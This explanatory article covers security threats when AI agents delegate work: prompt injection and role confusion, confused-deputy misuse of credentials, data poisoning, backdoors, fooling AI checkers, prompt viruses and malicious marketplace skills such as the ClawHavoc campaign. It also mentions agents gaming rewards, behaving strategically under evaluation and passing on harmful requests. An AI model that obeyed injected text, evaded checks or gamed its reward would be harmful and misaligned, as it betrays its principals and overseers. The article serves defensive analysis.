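# Security threats in AI agent ecosystems: malicious delegatees, malicious delegators and self-propagating prompts

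## How agents hand tasks to one another, and why text can carry commands

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps and can act through tools such as email, files or code. Agents increasingly pass parts of their work to other agents, which creates security problems that a lone chatbot does not have. The agent that assigns a task and the agent that accepts it may each cheat the other, and malicious text can travel between them. These attacks are possible because a language model receives commands and information through the same channel, and because an agent that accepts a task usually also gets some power to act on someone else's behalf.

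### What an agent reads

Unlike a chatbot, which answers and stops, an agent works in a loop. The model reads its input and writes out an action, such as opening a web page. A surrounding program carries out the action and adds the outcome to the input, which the model reads again to pick the next action. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against such systems, defines an agentic system in terms of this loop, as one that keeps track of its current state, observes its surroundings and uses the outcome of one action to choose the next.

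The model's context is everything it reads at one step. This includes the developer's system prompt, which contains standing instructions, and the user's request. The rest is material the model encounters during the task, such as web pages, documents, program output, emails and messages from other agents.

Many agents also keep files between sessions and load them at the start of each one. These files serve as the model's memory, because the model itself remembers nothing from one session to the next. OpenClaw, a free open-source agent that people mostly reach through messaging apps, works this way. *Agent workspace*, a page of its documentation, lists a file of operating instructions, one for persona and boundaries, and one on the user's preferences, all of which load in every session. A file of long-term memories loads only in the owner's private session, not in group chats. OpenClaw's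 default instructions require the agent to read these files before it responds to anyone and to keep the persona file current, so the agent helps write the text that will later instruct it.

Memory works much the same way in the Hermes agent. According to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, when a user tells the agent a fact, the agent saves it, and the entry is included in the system prompt from the next session on. Text from a conversation then appears in the same place as the developer's instructions.

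### One stream of text

The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. Developers tag each part with a role, such as system, user or tool, and train the model to rank the roles. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe this ranking in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. The system prompt outranks the user, and the model should treat tool output as information, never as a command.

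Models learn this ranking in training, and nothing in their architecture enforces it. As *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out, text from sources of very different trustworthiness ends up in one sequence, and the same network layers process all of it. Older software had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which a visitor types a fragment of a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers largely eliminated it by fixing the command before the visitor's input arrives, so that whatever the visitor types stays data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix. A database engine treats commands and data as different kinds of thing, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the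 tokens so far. Labels and warnings around untrusted text help, but they create no hard boundary, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also concludes.

Ye and colleagues tried to measure how a model tells who is speaking. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained simple classifiers, which they call role probes, to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were the same, the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. The researchers then gave the models text written like a user's request but tagged as the output of a tool. In three of the models, the probes assigned a probability of 79 to 88 per cent to the user role and 9 to 18 per cent to the tool role, so the style of the text had overridden its tag.

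Agents were also more likely to obey injected text when this confusion was greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the probes showed the least confusion to 70 per cent where they showed the most. This correlation could have another cause, but the researchers also reworded one type of injected text to keep its argument but remove the imitated style, and its success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. That is fairly strong evidence that the style is partly responsible for the obedience.

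Models do not obey everything they read. In a plainer test by the same researchers, in which a web page contained a fake user command, all but one of the models complied in 0 to 2 per cent of cases. The exception, a small open model, complied in 26 per cent. The reason for the resistance is disputed. Models may recognise the web page as data, in which case they should ignore any order in it, however worded, or they may have learned only what typical attacks look like, in which case they will miss new ones. Ye and colleagues favour the second explanation and point out that patient human attackers still get success rates near 100 per cent against models with almost perfect benchmark scores. Their experiments used models from 2025, so the percentages will go out of date sooner than the mechanism.

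### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is text that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) distinguishes two types by how the instruction reaches the model. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the application, while in indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in something the application will fetch, such as a web page, document or tool response.

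In David C's example, a recruiter has a model score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate adds a hidden line telling the model to approve the CV for interview. The model is supposed to assess that line as part of the CV, and if it approves the candidate instead, the injection has worked. This injection is indirect because the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system. If the recruiter had put a chat window on the careers page and the candidate had typed the same line there, the injection would have been direct.

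A manager might write the same line to the recruiter on any working day. It is an attack only because of where it appears and who put it there, which is one reason filters that look for bad wording have difficulty detecting it.

A planted instruction can fail. The model may read the hidden line and still score the CV on its merits. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* therefore separates the presence of an injection from its success. A count of planted instructions is a poor measure of how many agents obeyed them. The hidden line may also never reach the model if another program first reduces the CV to a list of qualifications.

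### Delegation and the chain from A to C

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as the transfer of a task together with authority and responsibility. The delegator hands the task to a delegatee, who may use certain powers and must answer for the outcome. Either can be a human or an AI. Software already delegates to people, as when a ride-hailing system assigns trips to drivers. An ordinary request to an agent is also delegation. *Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a traveller who once compared flights across several sites and now just names a destination, a weekend and a budget. An agent does the comparing and booking, possibly with help from other agents.

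Suppose a firm asks agent A for a market report. A hires agent B to gather the data, and B hires agent C to clean it by removing duplicates and converting currencies. In this delegation chain, B is both A's delegatee and C's delegator.

| Hand-over | What passes down | What passes up |
|---|---|---|
| Firm to A | The request, the firm's own sales figures, a login to a paid statistics service | The report, and a statement that it is complete |
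| A to B | A list of the data A needs, the login | The data, and a claim that it covers the market |
| B to C | The raw tables, access to the folder that holds them | The clean tables, and a claim that no real entry went missing |

Tomašev and colleagues recommend privilege attenuation, which means that an agent delegating part of its task should pass on only the permissions that part requires. This limits the damage if an agent at the far end of the chain is compromised. In the example, B needs the login but C does not, so B should not pass it to C.

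Oversight weakens as the chain of delegation gets longer. A has an agreement with B, and B has one with C, but A has none with C and may be unable to monitor C at all. B may prefer to keep C's identity secret from A. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B monitor C and send A a signed report on C's work. The signature shows who wrote the report and that nobody has altered it since, but not that B checked C's tables properly. A therefore still needs a reason to trust B's checking, which the framework would provide by having a third party certify it. How easily A can check the work itself also depends on the task. If C had written a program, A could test it, but a wrong figure in a market report looks much like a right one.

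Nearly everything that moves along this chain is text, and each piece ends up in some model's context. C's tables go into B's context, and B's summary of them goes into A's. A sentence that C wrote, or copied from a web page without noticing, can therefore reach an agent that has never dealt with C. Messages from A to B are harder to guard against. A model can in principle learn never to take orders from a web page, but following A's orders is B's job. B has to work out which orders A was entitled to give, and whether they came from A at all. A prompt virus, a prompt that makes the agent reading it pass it on to other agents, travels along these same connections.

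### Disloyal agents and loyal ones that somebody tricks

Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, which arises when a delegator (the "principal") gives work to a delegatee (the "agent", human or not) with different interests. The delegatee knows more about the work than the delegator, and can use that advantage to cut corners or hide what went wrong. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day AI agents arguably have no such hidden agenda, though they note laboratory experiments in which models behaved strategically under evaluation. A badly chosen measure of success can have a similar effect without any agenda. If B rewards C for tables without errors, C can delete every row that causes problems. And when A, B and C work for different owners, the owners' own interests can create a conflict even if the models have no hidden agenda.

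A loyal delegatee can also do damage. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, and they could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write in that directory, then let it overwrite the billing records.

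No part of the system had malfunctioned. Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected each one. The compiler could not refuse all files in other directories, because customers had good reasons to name them. Refusing only the billing file would not be enough either, because other files were also sensitive and somebody would have to keep extending the list. He argued that the problem arose because the compiler drew authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and could not state which one it was using. He favoured capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to write to it. A customer without permission for the billing file would then have no capability to give the compiler, and knowing the file's name would not help.

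A confused deputy is a trusted program tricked into misusing authority it rightly holds. B could become one, because it legitimately holds A's login to the statistics service and also reads whatever C sends back. If a line in C's tables leads B to use the login for C's purposes, B has not deliberately betrayed anyone, and the request looks to the service like one from a valid customer. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that this sets them apart from Hardy's compiler, which could be fixed. The comparison seems right, but if anything it understates the problem, because the compiler could tell which words came from the customer, and the findings on role confusion suggest that a model may not be able to.

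The two failures can look identical to A, because in both cases it receives a bad table and a claim that all is well. C may have cheated, or it may have been misled by a web page. Replacing C helps if it cheated, but if a page misled it, an honest replacement that reads the same page may fail in the same way.

### Chains already in use

OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* documentation, as of May 2026, describes a three-level chain in which a main agent can start an orchestrator, which starts workers. The third level is off by default, and one setting turns it on. Each level sees reports only from the agents directly below it, much as A hears from B and never from C. The software gives each report a status based on how the run ended, so a worker cannot pass off a crashed run as a finished one, but the status does not cover whether the work is any good. The design falls short of what Tomašev and colleagues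 recommend on credentials, because sub-agents can fall back on the main agent's logins and OpenClaw did not yet support full isolation.

Coding agents can also be links in such a chain. An OpenClaw agent can launch OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code or Google's Gemini CLI and give them work. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026), published in September, describes a new major version of the platform with changes to memory, security and collaboration, among other features. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, likes to put one agent in charge of another. In TechRadar's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*, he describes a working agent that has to negotiate with a second agent for permission. He says this greatly increases his trust in letting the first one run.

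In chains like these, one owner typically starts every agent and can stop them all. In the market-report example, B and C may belong to strangers, but open markets in which agents hire unknown agents are still largely something that researchers propose and expect. Strangers' work also reaches agents by other routes, such as plug-ins. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, launched an open-source agent application called Harness in August 2026. By the company's own count, Harness had 1.54 million daily users on 4 November, up from about 271,000 at the end of September. The Business Times' *DeepSeek’s AI agent platform hits 1.54 million daily users* also reports that DeepSeek counts about 35,000 plug-ins and that an official marketplace for them is on the way. The average user's agents process about 60 million tokens a day, far more text than that user could read.

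## Three places an attack can come from

Tomašev and colleagues list 17 threats to systems in which agents delegate tasks, and sort them into three groups by where the attack comes from. A malicious delegatee accepts a task in order to do harm, while a malicious delegator hands out a task for a harmful or illegal purpose. Ecosystem-level threats concern the network that agents share, including its marketplaces, its payment systems and the web pages that agents read.

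The table applies the list to the firm that wants a market report, where A hires B to gather data and B hires C to clean it. Most of these attacks could also happen at other hand-overs in the chain.

| Origin | Attack | What happens | In the market-report chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious delegatee | Data exfiltration | The delegatee steals data it received for the task | A sells the firm's sales figures to a competitor |
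| | Data poisoning | It returns subtly false data, in the result or in progress reports | C changes a few figures in the tables |
| | Verification subversion | It tricks the AI that checks its work | C hides a note in the tables for B's checking model |
| | Resource exhaustion | It uses up computing power or overloads a shared service | B floods the statistics service with queries |
| | Unauthorised access | It uses malware to gain permissions nobody gave it | C returns a file that opens B's other folders |
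| | Backdoor implanting | It does the task properly but hides a weakness for later use | C delivers correct tables in a spreadsheet that will later let C in |
| Malicious delegator | Harmful task delegation | The delegator assigns an illegal or damaging task | The firm tells A to find the home addresses of a competitor's staff |
| | Vulnerability probing | It assigns harmless-looking tasks to find weak points | A gives B small jobs to learn which files B will open |
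| | Prompt injection and jailbreaking | It words the task so as to get past safety rules | A's order leads B to collect private data it would normally refuse to touch |
| | Model extraction | It uses a series of requests to copy the delegatee's system prompt, reasoning or training data | A builds a rival agent from B's answers |
| | Reputation sabotage | It reports a failure that did not happen | B receives correct tables and gives C a bad rating |
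| Ecosystem | Sybil attack | One party poses as many to sway ratings or auctions | C's owner invents fifty customers who praise C |
| | Collusion | Agents fix prices or blacklist competitors | Every data-cleaning agent quotes B the same inflated price |
| | Agent trap | Content in the environment contains instructions that take over an agent | A web page leads B to send its login to a stranger |
| | Prompt virus ("agentic virus" in the original) | A prompt makes an agent do harm and reproduce the prompt | B copies a malicious line from C's tables into its summary for A |
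| | Protocol exploitation | Someone exploits a bug in a payment or auction system | A stranger withdraws C's fee from escrow |
| | Model monoculture ("cognitive monoculture") | Many agents depend on a few models, so one flaw affects them all | A, B and C all miss the same false figure |

Monoculture is an odd entry in a list of attacks, because A, B and C can all make the same mistake without anyone attacking them. But it helps an attacker, since a trick that works on A will probably work on B and C too.

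The definitions also mix two criteria. Attacks are grouped by where they come from, but a delegatee counts as malicious only if it accepts the task "with the intent to cause harm". An attack usually comes from a party that intends harm, but not always.

### Hard cases

Suppose B is gathering data in good faith when it reads a web page with a hidden instruction, follows it and sends the login to a stranger. Under the definitions, this is an agent trap, and B is not a malicious delegatee. A cannot easily tell this from theft by B, but its first steps should be much the same in either case. It should cancel the login and stop relying on B's output, because B may still be following the stranger's instructions.

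*Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on delegation inside companies, treats a hijacked B and a disloyal B as the same threat. Its threat model assumes that an attacker can take full control of any one party, whether a sub-agent, a tool server or the orchestrator that assigns the work. This baseline is a poor fit for collusion and prompt viruses, which can involve several compromised parties, a case the paper treats as a separate question.

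Because B sits between A and C, it could alter C's figures before passing them to A, then hide this by giving C a false bad rating. B would then be a malicious delegatee towards A and a malicious delegator towards C in the same plan. The labels therefore apply only to a particular hand-over, and an agent can have both at once. In the framework of Tomašev and colleagues, A holds B liable for a loss that C caused, and B then has to recover the money from C. A can be compensated this way without learning where the attack began, so compensation does little to prevent the next attack.

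An honest agent may also pass on a harmful order. If the firm wants the home addresses of a competitor's staff and A hires B to find them, A becomes the delegator of a harmful task without wishing anyone harm. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) sorts the agent's behaviour into three outcomes. The agent can refuse and delegate nothing, remove the harmful purpose before delegating, or pass on the harmful request, perhaps slightly reworded. The evaluator classifies the behaviour by the instruction the agent sent, or the lack of one, and does not consider the agent's motives.

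Tomašev and colleagues explain such obedience with the "zone of indifference", a term from organisation theory for the orders a subordinate carries out without thinking. They argue that for current models the zone includes any request that does not set off a safety filter. Each agent in a long chain may then act as an "unthinking router" that passes on somebody else's harmful request.

Even a careful agent may see no sign of an attack when the task is split among several agents. If the firm asks one agent for names, another for addresses and C to merge two lists, C sees an ordinary clean-up job. Tomašev and colleagues concede that harmful intent often becomes visible only when someone combines the results. They want agents to question requests that are technically safe but ambiguous in context, and to ask a human where necessary. They also warn that people who get too many such questions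 start approving requests out of habit.

Finally, there may be no attacker. If a bug makes C drop every company with an accent in its name, the tables are as wrong as if C had poisoned them, but the list of threats doesn't include bugs. Misaligned goals are harder to classify. When C deletes difficult rows to get its reward for error-free tables, it works against B's interests without aiming to cause harm. Tomašev and colleagues discuss faulty rewards outside their paper's security section. A model that deliberately concealed its aims from B would be closer to their malicious delegatee.

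Other researchers draw this line in different places. Truong-Le and colleagues exclude ordinary model errors and hallucinations. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, include deceptive misalignment if somebody induced or implanted it, or if it is exploitable as a security failure. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, use "failure modes", the specific ways a system of agents can fail. A failure mode doesn't require an attacker, so this approach can cover C's bug without anyone having to decide whether C is malicious.

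### Whether intent matters

A defender can see an agent's messages, actions and results, but has to infer its intent. Reid and colleagues make clear that by agents "colluding" they mean a pattern of behaviour and its effects, and are not claiming that the systems have human-like intent.

Much of the defence does not depend on whether an agent is malicious, mistaken or hijacked. If B never gives C the login, C cannot leak it. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach further and traces six threats to missing safeguards instead of types of attacker. For example, when a sub-agent exceeds its authority, the paper blames permission systems that do not force permissions to shrink at each hand-over. Zou, Guo and colleagues have an interest in this diagnosis because they are proposing a protocol that would supply the safeguard, but the diagnosis applies to disloyal and hijacked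 agents alike.

The penalties that Tomašev and colleagues propose also depend mostly on outcomes. A delegatee deposits money before starting work and can lose it if the delegator successfully disputes the result. An error found after the dispute deadline still lowers the delegatee's reputation score. This seems harsh on the owner of a hijacked agent, though it gives owners a reason to make their agents harder to hijack.

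Intent matters more when B decides how to check C's work. A random sample of rows will probably reveal a bug that drops accented names, but a saboteur who knows which rows B samples will leave those rows alone. To catch sabotage, B has to keep the sample secret or check against an independent source. B can do this without knowing C's intent, but it does need to decide whether sabotage is likely enough to justify the extra work.

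### The objection from overlap

Prompt injection appears in all three groups. C can use it on B's checking model, A can use it on B, and whoever writes a web page can use it on any agent that reads the page. The main objection to the scheme is therefore that it seems to split a single weakness into three. Truong-Le and colleagues instead treat malicious instructions in web pages, emails, documents and tool outputs as one mechanism when those instructions exploit the same confusion between instructions and data. Their grouping is more useful to a researcher who wants to train that weakness out of models.

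For B's owner, however, it is useful to know where an attack comes from, because the origin suggests whom to distrust and where to put a check. To guard against C, the owner must protect the model that inspects C's tables. To guard against A, the owner must screen incoming orders before B acts on them, and Tomašev and colleagues recommend a filter for this. Neither check covers the web pages B fetches. The right response also depends on the origin, because B can stop hiring C or stop working for A, but it has no contract with whoever wrote a web page.

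This reply is convincing for planning but less so for diagnosis. If C copies a malicious line from a web page and sends it to B, B often knows only that it came from C. The practical answer is to check text where it arrives, whoever wrote it, and to keep records so that blame can be assigned later. Tomašev and colleagues ask for a tamper-proof record of who delegated what to whom. B could use that record to trace the line to C, but not to the web page unless C also logged what it had read.

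### Other ways to sort the same threats

The best-known practical list is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025 by OWASP, a non-profit organisation that ranks software risks (OWASP, 2025). It groups entries by what goes wrong in an application, and OWASP designed them in response to real incidents. The entry on goal hijacking, for instance, cites EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts caused AI assistants to leak data.

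The list covers damage that can happen without an attacker. Auth0, which sells login software, summarises the entry on cascading failures as a single fault that spreads and grows across a network of agents. Other entries are very broad. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes "rogue agents" as compromised or malicious agents that may collude, replicate themselves or hijack workflows. This description combines threats that Tomašev and colleagues treat separately and that call for different responses. None of the ten headings is specifically about a delegator that cheats the agent it hires, for example by making false complaints.

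Baek and colleagues, writing in September 2026, deal with overlap by allowing it. They reviewed 66 studies and describe 32 families of threats on four axes:

- the part of the system affected, such as memory;
- the boundary where the threat enters or spreads, such as the one between an agent and its tools;
- the security property violated, such as confidentiality;
- the kind of agent system in which researchers have tested the threat.

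A threat can have several labels on each axis, which separates cases that a single criterion would merge. For example, two of the experiments they compare involve the boundary between agents, but one redirected the agents' behaviour and the other extracted personal data. The scheme has no axis for the attacker. The agent-to-agent label doesn't specify direction, so it covers agent A deceiving agent B and the reverse. The evidence is also lopsided, since 16 of the 22 experimental studies they examined in detail tested single agents.

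In their November 2026 systematisation, Truong-Le and colleagues sort attacks by cause. They assign each of their 284 attacks to exactly one of eight classes, according to its decisive mechanism. If a line in C's tables hijacks B because B mistakes it for an instruction, the attack is prompt injection, whether C wrote the line or copied it. They record the attacker's access and the point of insertion as separate labels, which do not determine the class. No class covers market abuses such as price-fixing or false ratings. The multi-agent class has only 18 attacks, partly because it is limited to those in which interaction between agents is essential.

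Putting each attack in only one class also requires judgement. Two coders working independently chose the same class for about 79 per cent of the 159 attacks for which the researchers could compare their choices. They disagreed more about what counted as a separate attack, and only 164 of 367 entries appeared on both lists.

Some schemes classify attacks by the part of the agent they target. A later Google DeepMind paper, described by The Decoder, divides agent traps into six categories, aimed at perception, reasoning, memory, action, the dynamics between agents, and the human supervisor. These categories expand a single row of the table above, and Franklin co-authored both papers. In *From Thinker to Society*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object to classifying threats by component, arguing that the most dangerous threats often arise where components interact, as when a faulty memory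 search misleads the agent's planning.

Reid and colleagues distinguish between agents governed by one organisation, by several organisations under shared rules, and by nobody. Who governs the agents determines who can respond to an attack. A firm that owns A, B and C can shut down all three, and a malicious delegator among them would have to be hijacked, faulty or controlled by an insider. If strangers own B and C, the firm depends on contracts or public infrastructure. After consulting companies in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues concluded that organisations rarely connect agents by design, except where coding agents start their own workers. Threats that require a marketplace of strangers are therefore mainly a future concern.

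## Malicious delegatees: abusing the task and corrupting the result

A malicious delegatee can abuse what it receives for a task or corrupt the result it returns. Data theft, unauthorised access and resource exhaustion abuse the data, permissions and computing power that come with the task. Data poisoning, backdoors and attacks on the checker corrupt the result. The delegator has to guard against both kinds of harm, because a delegatee can return a flawless result and still have misused the data.

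Agents rarely delegate tasks to unknown parties yet, so the evidence comes from similar cases. Agents install add-ons from unknown publishers, and some of these add-ons are malicious. Researchers have also built teams of agents and made one member act maliciously towards the others.

### Abuse of what the delegatee receives

Data exfiltration doesn't show in the result and can't be reversed. If A sells the firm's sales figures to a competitor, the firm still has them, and the market report may be excellent. The firm can cancel a login that A has leaked, but the competitor will still know last quarter's sales.

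Giving each delegatee as little as possible reduces what it can steal, but C has to read the tables to clean them. For such cases, Tomašev and colleagues suggest sealed computing environments that prove which code they are running before any data goes in. A delegator can also plant a fake credential among the real ones and watch whether anybody uses it, though this catches only thieves who try that credential.

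Unlike exfiltration, which involves data the delegatee had permission to read, unauthorised access goes beyond the delegatee's permissions. With current agent software, an attacker often doesn't need to break in. Many agents install skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular kind of task. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing prevents a skill from using the authority of the agent that runs it. If the agent is logged in to its owner's email, a malicious skill can send messages from that account, and the session looks ordinary to the mail provider.

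Resource exhaustion can overload a service or just run up the bill. An honest agent stuck in a loop produces the same traffic, so a flood of queries is weak evidence of malicious intent and may not even show which agent is responsible. Zou and colleagues trace this attribution problem to linking usage to an API key, a code that works like a password for software, instead of to an individual agent. If two agents share a key, the firm sees a single bill. A spending limit for each agent caps the loss whether the cause is malice or a malfunction.

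### Corruption of what the delegatee returns

C might poison the tables by understating sales in one region so that the firm stays out of that market. C wants the changes to be large enough to mislead the firm but few enough to escape notice. C can also send B false progress reports, which lets the deception start before C delivers anything.

A backdoor leaves the result useful now and makes it harmful later. If C poisons the tables, anyone can find the false figures by comparing them with a reliable source. That comparison reveals nothing if C plants a backdoor instead, because every figure is correct. The harm begins only when something triggers it, such as a date, a particular input or someone opening the file on a machine with valuable access. Tomašev and colleagues note that a third party, not only C, may exploit the backdoor.

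B has to check what a file contains to find poisoned data, and what the file can do to find a backdoor. A plain list of numbers leaves little room for a backdoor, a spreadsheet with embedded code leaves plenty, and a finished program leaves even more. B can therefore partly protect itself by asking C for plain text, but not when the task is to produce software.

Some results fit both descriptions. Suppose C delivers a spreadsheet whose formulas show the right figures until January and wrong ones afterwards. It eventually produces false data, but when delivered it is a backdoor, because the figures are still correct and a date triggers the harm. Truong-Le and colleagues make a similar distinction, classing an attack as a backdoor if a trigger activates something already implanted.

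Researchers have demonstrated this delay in agents themselves. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) cites two studies, *BadAgent* and *Watch Out for Your Agents!*, in which malicious behaviour implanted in an agent's workflow stayed inactive until particular interactions triggered it. According to the survey, recovery is much harder once agents share a memory. If B has copied C's material into notes that A also uses, deleting C's file leaves the copied material in those notes.

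A delegatee can also put text in its result that leads an AI reviewer to approve the work. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the delegatee may share its weaknesses.

### How much a spot check finds

B will seldom check everything, since checking could take as much work as doing the task. Suppose C returns 10,000 records, 20 of them false, and B checks 100 at random. Each false record has a 99 per cent chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that B misses all 20 is about 0.99 to the power of 20, or 82 per cent.

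For a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false record, B must cut the chance of missing them all from 82 per cent to 5 per cent. Each record's chance of staying out of the sample must then be the twentieth root of 0.05, or about 0.861, so B has to check nearly 14 per cent of the records, or about 1,400.

| False records among 10,000 | Chance that 100 random checks miss them all | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
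|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 9,500 |
| 5 | 95% | 4,500 |
| 20 | 82% | 1,400 |
| 100 | 36% | 290 |

Random checks work well against widespread carelessness but not precise sabotage. If C needs to change only one figure, B has to check almost the whole file to be likely to find it. B can do better by identifying the figures the firm's decision depends on. If there are 50, B can check them all and sample the rest lightly.

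The number of checks B needs depends much more on the proportion of false records than on the size of the job. If C falsified 2,000 records in a million, again one in 500, B would need about 1,500 checks instead of 1,400. Sampling therefore takes relatively little work for large jobs, provided C has to falsify a fixed share of the records to achieve anything.

These figures assume that B recognises every false record it checks, which is optimistic when C has altered a value by 3 per cent. If B recognises only half of those it checks, 100 checks miss all 20 false records about 90 per cent of the time, and B needs about 2,800 checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

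B must also judge whether the errors it finds are sabotage or honest mistakes. If honest data-cleaners typically leave 20 errors in 10,000 records, a single false record is no evidence of sabotage. B would have to look for a pattern, such as errors that all favour the same company.

### When a deposit deters cheating

The deposits that Tomašev and colleagues propose can compensate for weak checking. Let *q* be the probability that B detects cheating, *G* what C gains by cheating undetected, and *S* the deposit that C forfeits if caught. C then profits from cheating on average when (1 − *q*)*G* is greater than *qS*.

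Suppose C stands to gain €1,000 by falsifying 20 records. If B checks 100 records, *q* is about 0.18, and the deposit has to be about €4,500 to make cheating unprofitable. If B checks 1,400 records, *q* is 0.95 and a deposit of €53 is enough. B can therefore choose between more checking and a larger deposit.

Large deposits can be costly for honest agents. If C's fee for the job is €200, a deposit of €4,500 is more than 22 times the fee, and a small operator may not have the money. Honest agents also lose disputes sometimes. If C lost its deposit this way in 2 per cent of jobs, it would lose an average of €90 per job, almost half the fee.

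The formula also assumes that C loses its gain when caught. This is plausible for poisoned tables, because B can discard them before anyone acts on them. But if C has already sold the firm's data, it keeps the money, and cheating pays whenever *G* is greater than *qS*. Even with a 95 per cent chance of detection, the deposit then has to exceed €1,050 instead of €53, so deposits are better suited to deterring corrupted results than data theft.

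Tomašev and colleagues require a delegator who disputes a result to post a matching deposit. If automatic rules cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides. The deposit discourages frivolous complaints, but it may also discourage justified ones. If B suspects that a few figures are wrong but decides that proving it isn't worth the risk, *q* falls even though B noticed the problem.

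Checks and deposits both fail when nobody can say what a correct result would be. If C is asked which market looks most promising, it can favour a client of its owner without saying anything false. Tomašev and colleagues concede that people can disagree about subjective tasks even when the criteria are precise. A panel might penalise an honest opinion it dislikes and accept a biased one.

Backdoors defeat both for a different reason, because the tests may never include the trigger. If one input in a million activates the backdoor, 10,000 random tests miss it 99 per cent of the time. An attacker can also choose a trigger that ordinary tests never use. As *q* approaches zero, the deposit needed to deter cheating grows without limit. The dispute period may also end before the trigger occurs, after which C risks only its reputation.

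Some attackers do not care about losing the sums involved here. A competitor that wants the firm to make a ruinous investment may value that outcome far more than any deposit a data-cleaner could reasonably post, and a criminal can post a deposit with stolen funds.

### Malicious skills on agent marketplaces

The marketplaces where agents get skills have mostly required no deposit. Publishing a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, required only a GitHub account at least a week old, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese security company. A publisher whose skills were removed lost little except the account.

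On 1 February 2026, the security company Koi disclosed a large campaign on ClawHub that it named ClawHavoc. Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills on the marketplace, with the help of an OpenClaw agent, and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which seemed to belong to this campaign. The attackers presented the skills as tools for tracking cryptocurrency wallets, summarising videos or doing other useful work. In the documentation, they told users to install a helper program first, which was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent out and that steals passwords, browser data, private files and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets.

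The main victim of this deception was the human who followed the instructions, so the attack resembles ordinary software fraud more than the hijacking of an agent. *MalSkillBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after analysing 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. Of these, 607 used a fake prerequisite of this kind, and most of the sample was familiar supply-chain abuse, in which attackers tamper with software before it reaches the user.

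A few skills come closer to the attacks that Tomašev and colleagues describe. Koi found two that searched a prediction market, apparently correctly, but a command hidden in the search function gave the attacker remote control of the computer. This is nearly a typical backdoor, except that it lay dormant only until the first ordinary search. A reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed it. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a stock-analysis skill that routed every request through the attacker's server. Such a skill can return accurate reports while the attacker sees which shares interest the user.

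Other skills rewrite the agent's instructions. *MalSkillBench* includes two that redefine the agent's identity and goals, which conventional malware has no reason to do.

Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary greatly. Two large audits, both with Yi Liu as co-first author, used the registries skills.rest and skillsmp.com. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for security flaws of any kind, while *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for deliberately malicious skills.

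| Count | Skills examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues, December 2025 | 31,132 on two registries | 26.1% with at least one flaw, 5.2% with a severe one |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues, January 2026 | 98,380 on the same registries | 157 malicious (0.16%) |
| Koi, 1 February 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 malicious (12%) |
| Antiy CERT, 5 February 2026 | ClawHub's history, including deleted skills | at least 1,184 malicious |
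| Koi, 16 February 2026 | more than 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 malicious (under 8%) |

The 26 per cent figure is the easiest to misread because it covers malicious code, careless code and patterns that are merely dangerous, such as automatically installing the newest version of somebody else's software. Liu, Wang and colleagues state that their scanner cannot reliably tell these apart. They tested it on 200 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand. About 87 per cent of the skills it flagged were flawed, and it found about 83 per cent of the flawed ones. They estimate that between 23 and 30 per cent of all skills are flawed. Some of the skills counted in the 26 per cent are security-testing tools, which are dangerous by design, and excluding them lowers the figure to 24.8 per cent. Zou and colleagues credit a 26 per cent finding to Cisco, but the number appears to come from this audit.

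Liu, Chen and colleagues used pattern-matching and a language model to flag 4,287 of the 98,380 skills. They ran each flagged skill in an isolated environment stocked with fake credentials, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers reviewed those 762 by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious. The registries removed all 157 after the team reported them.

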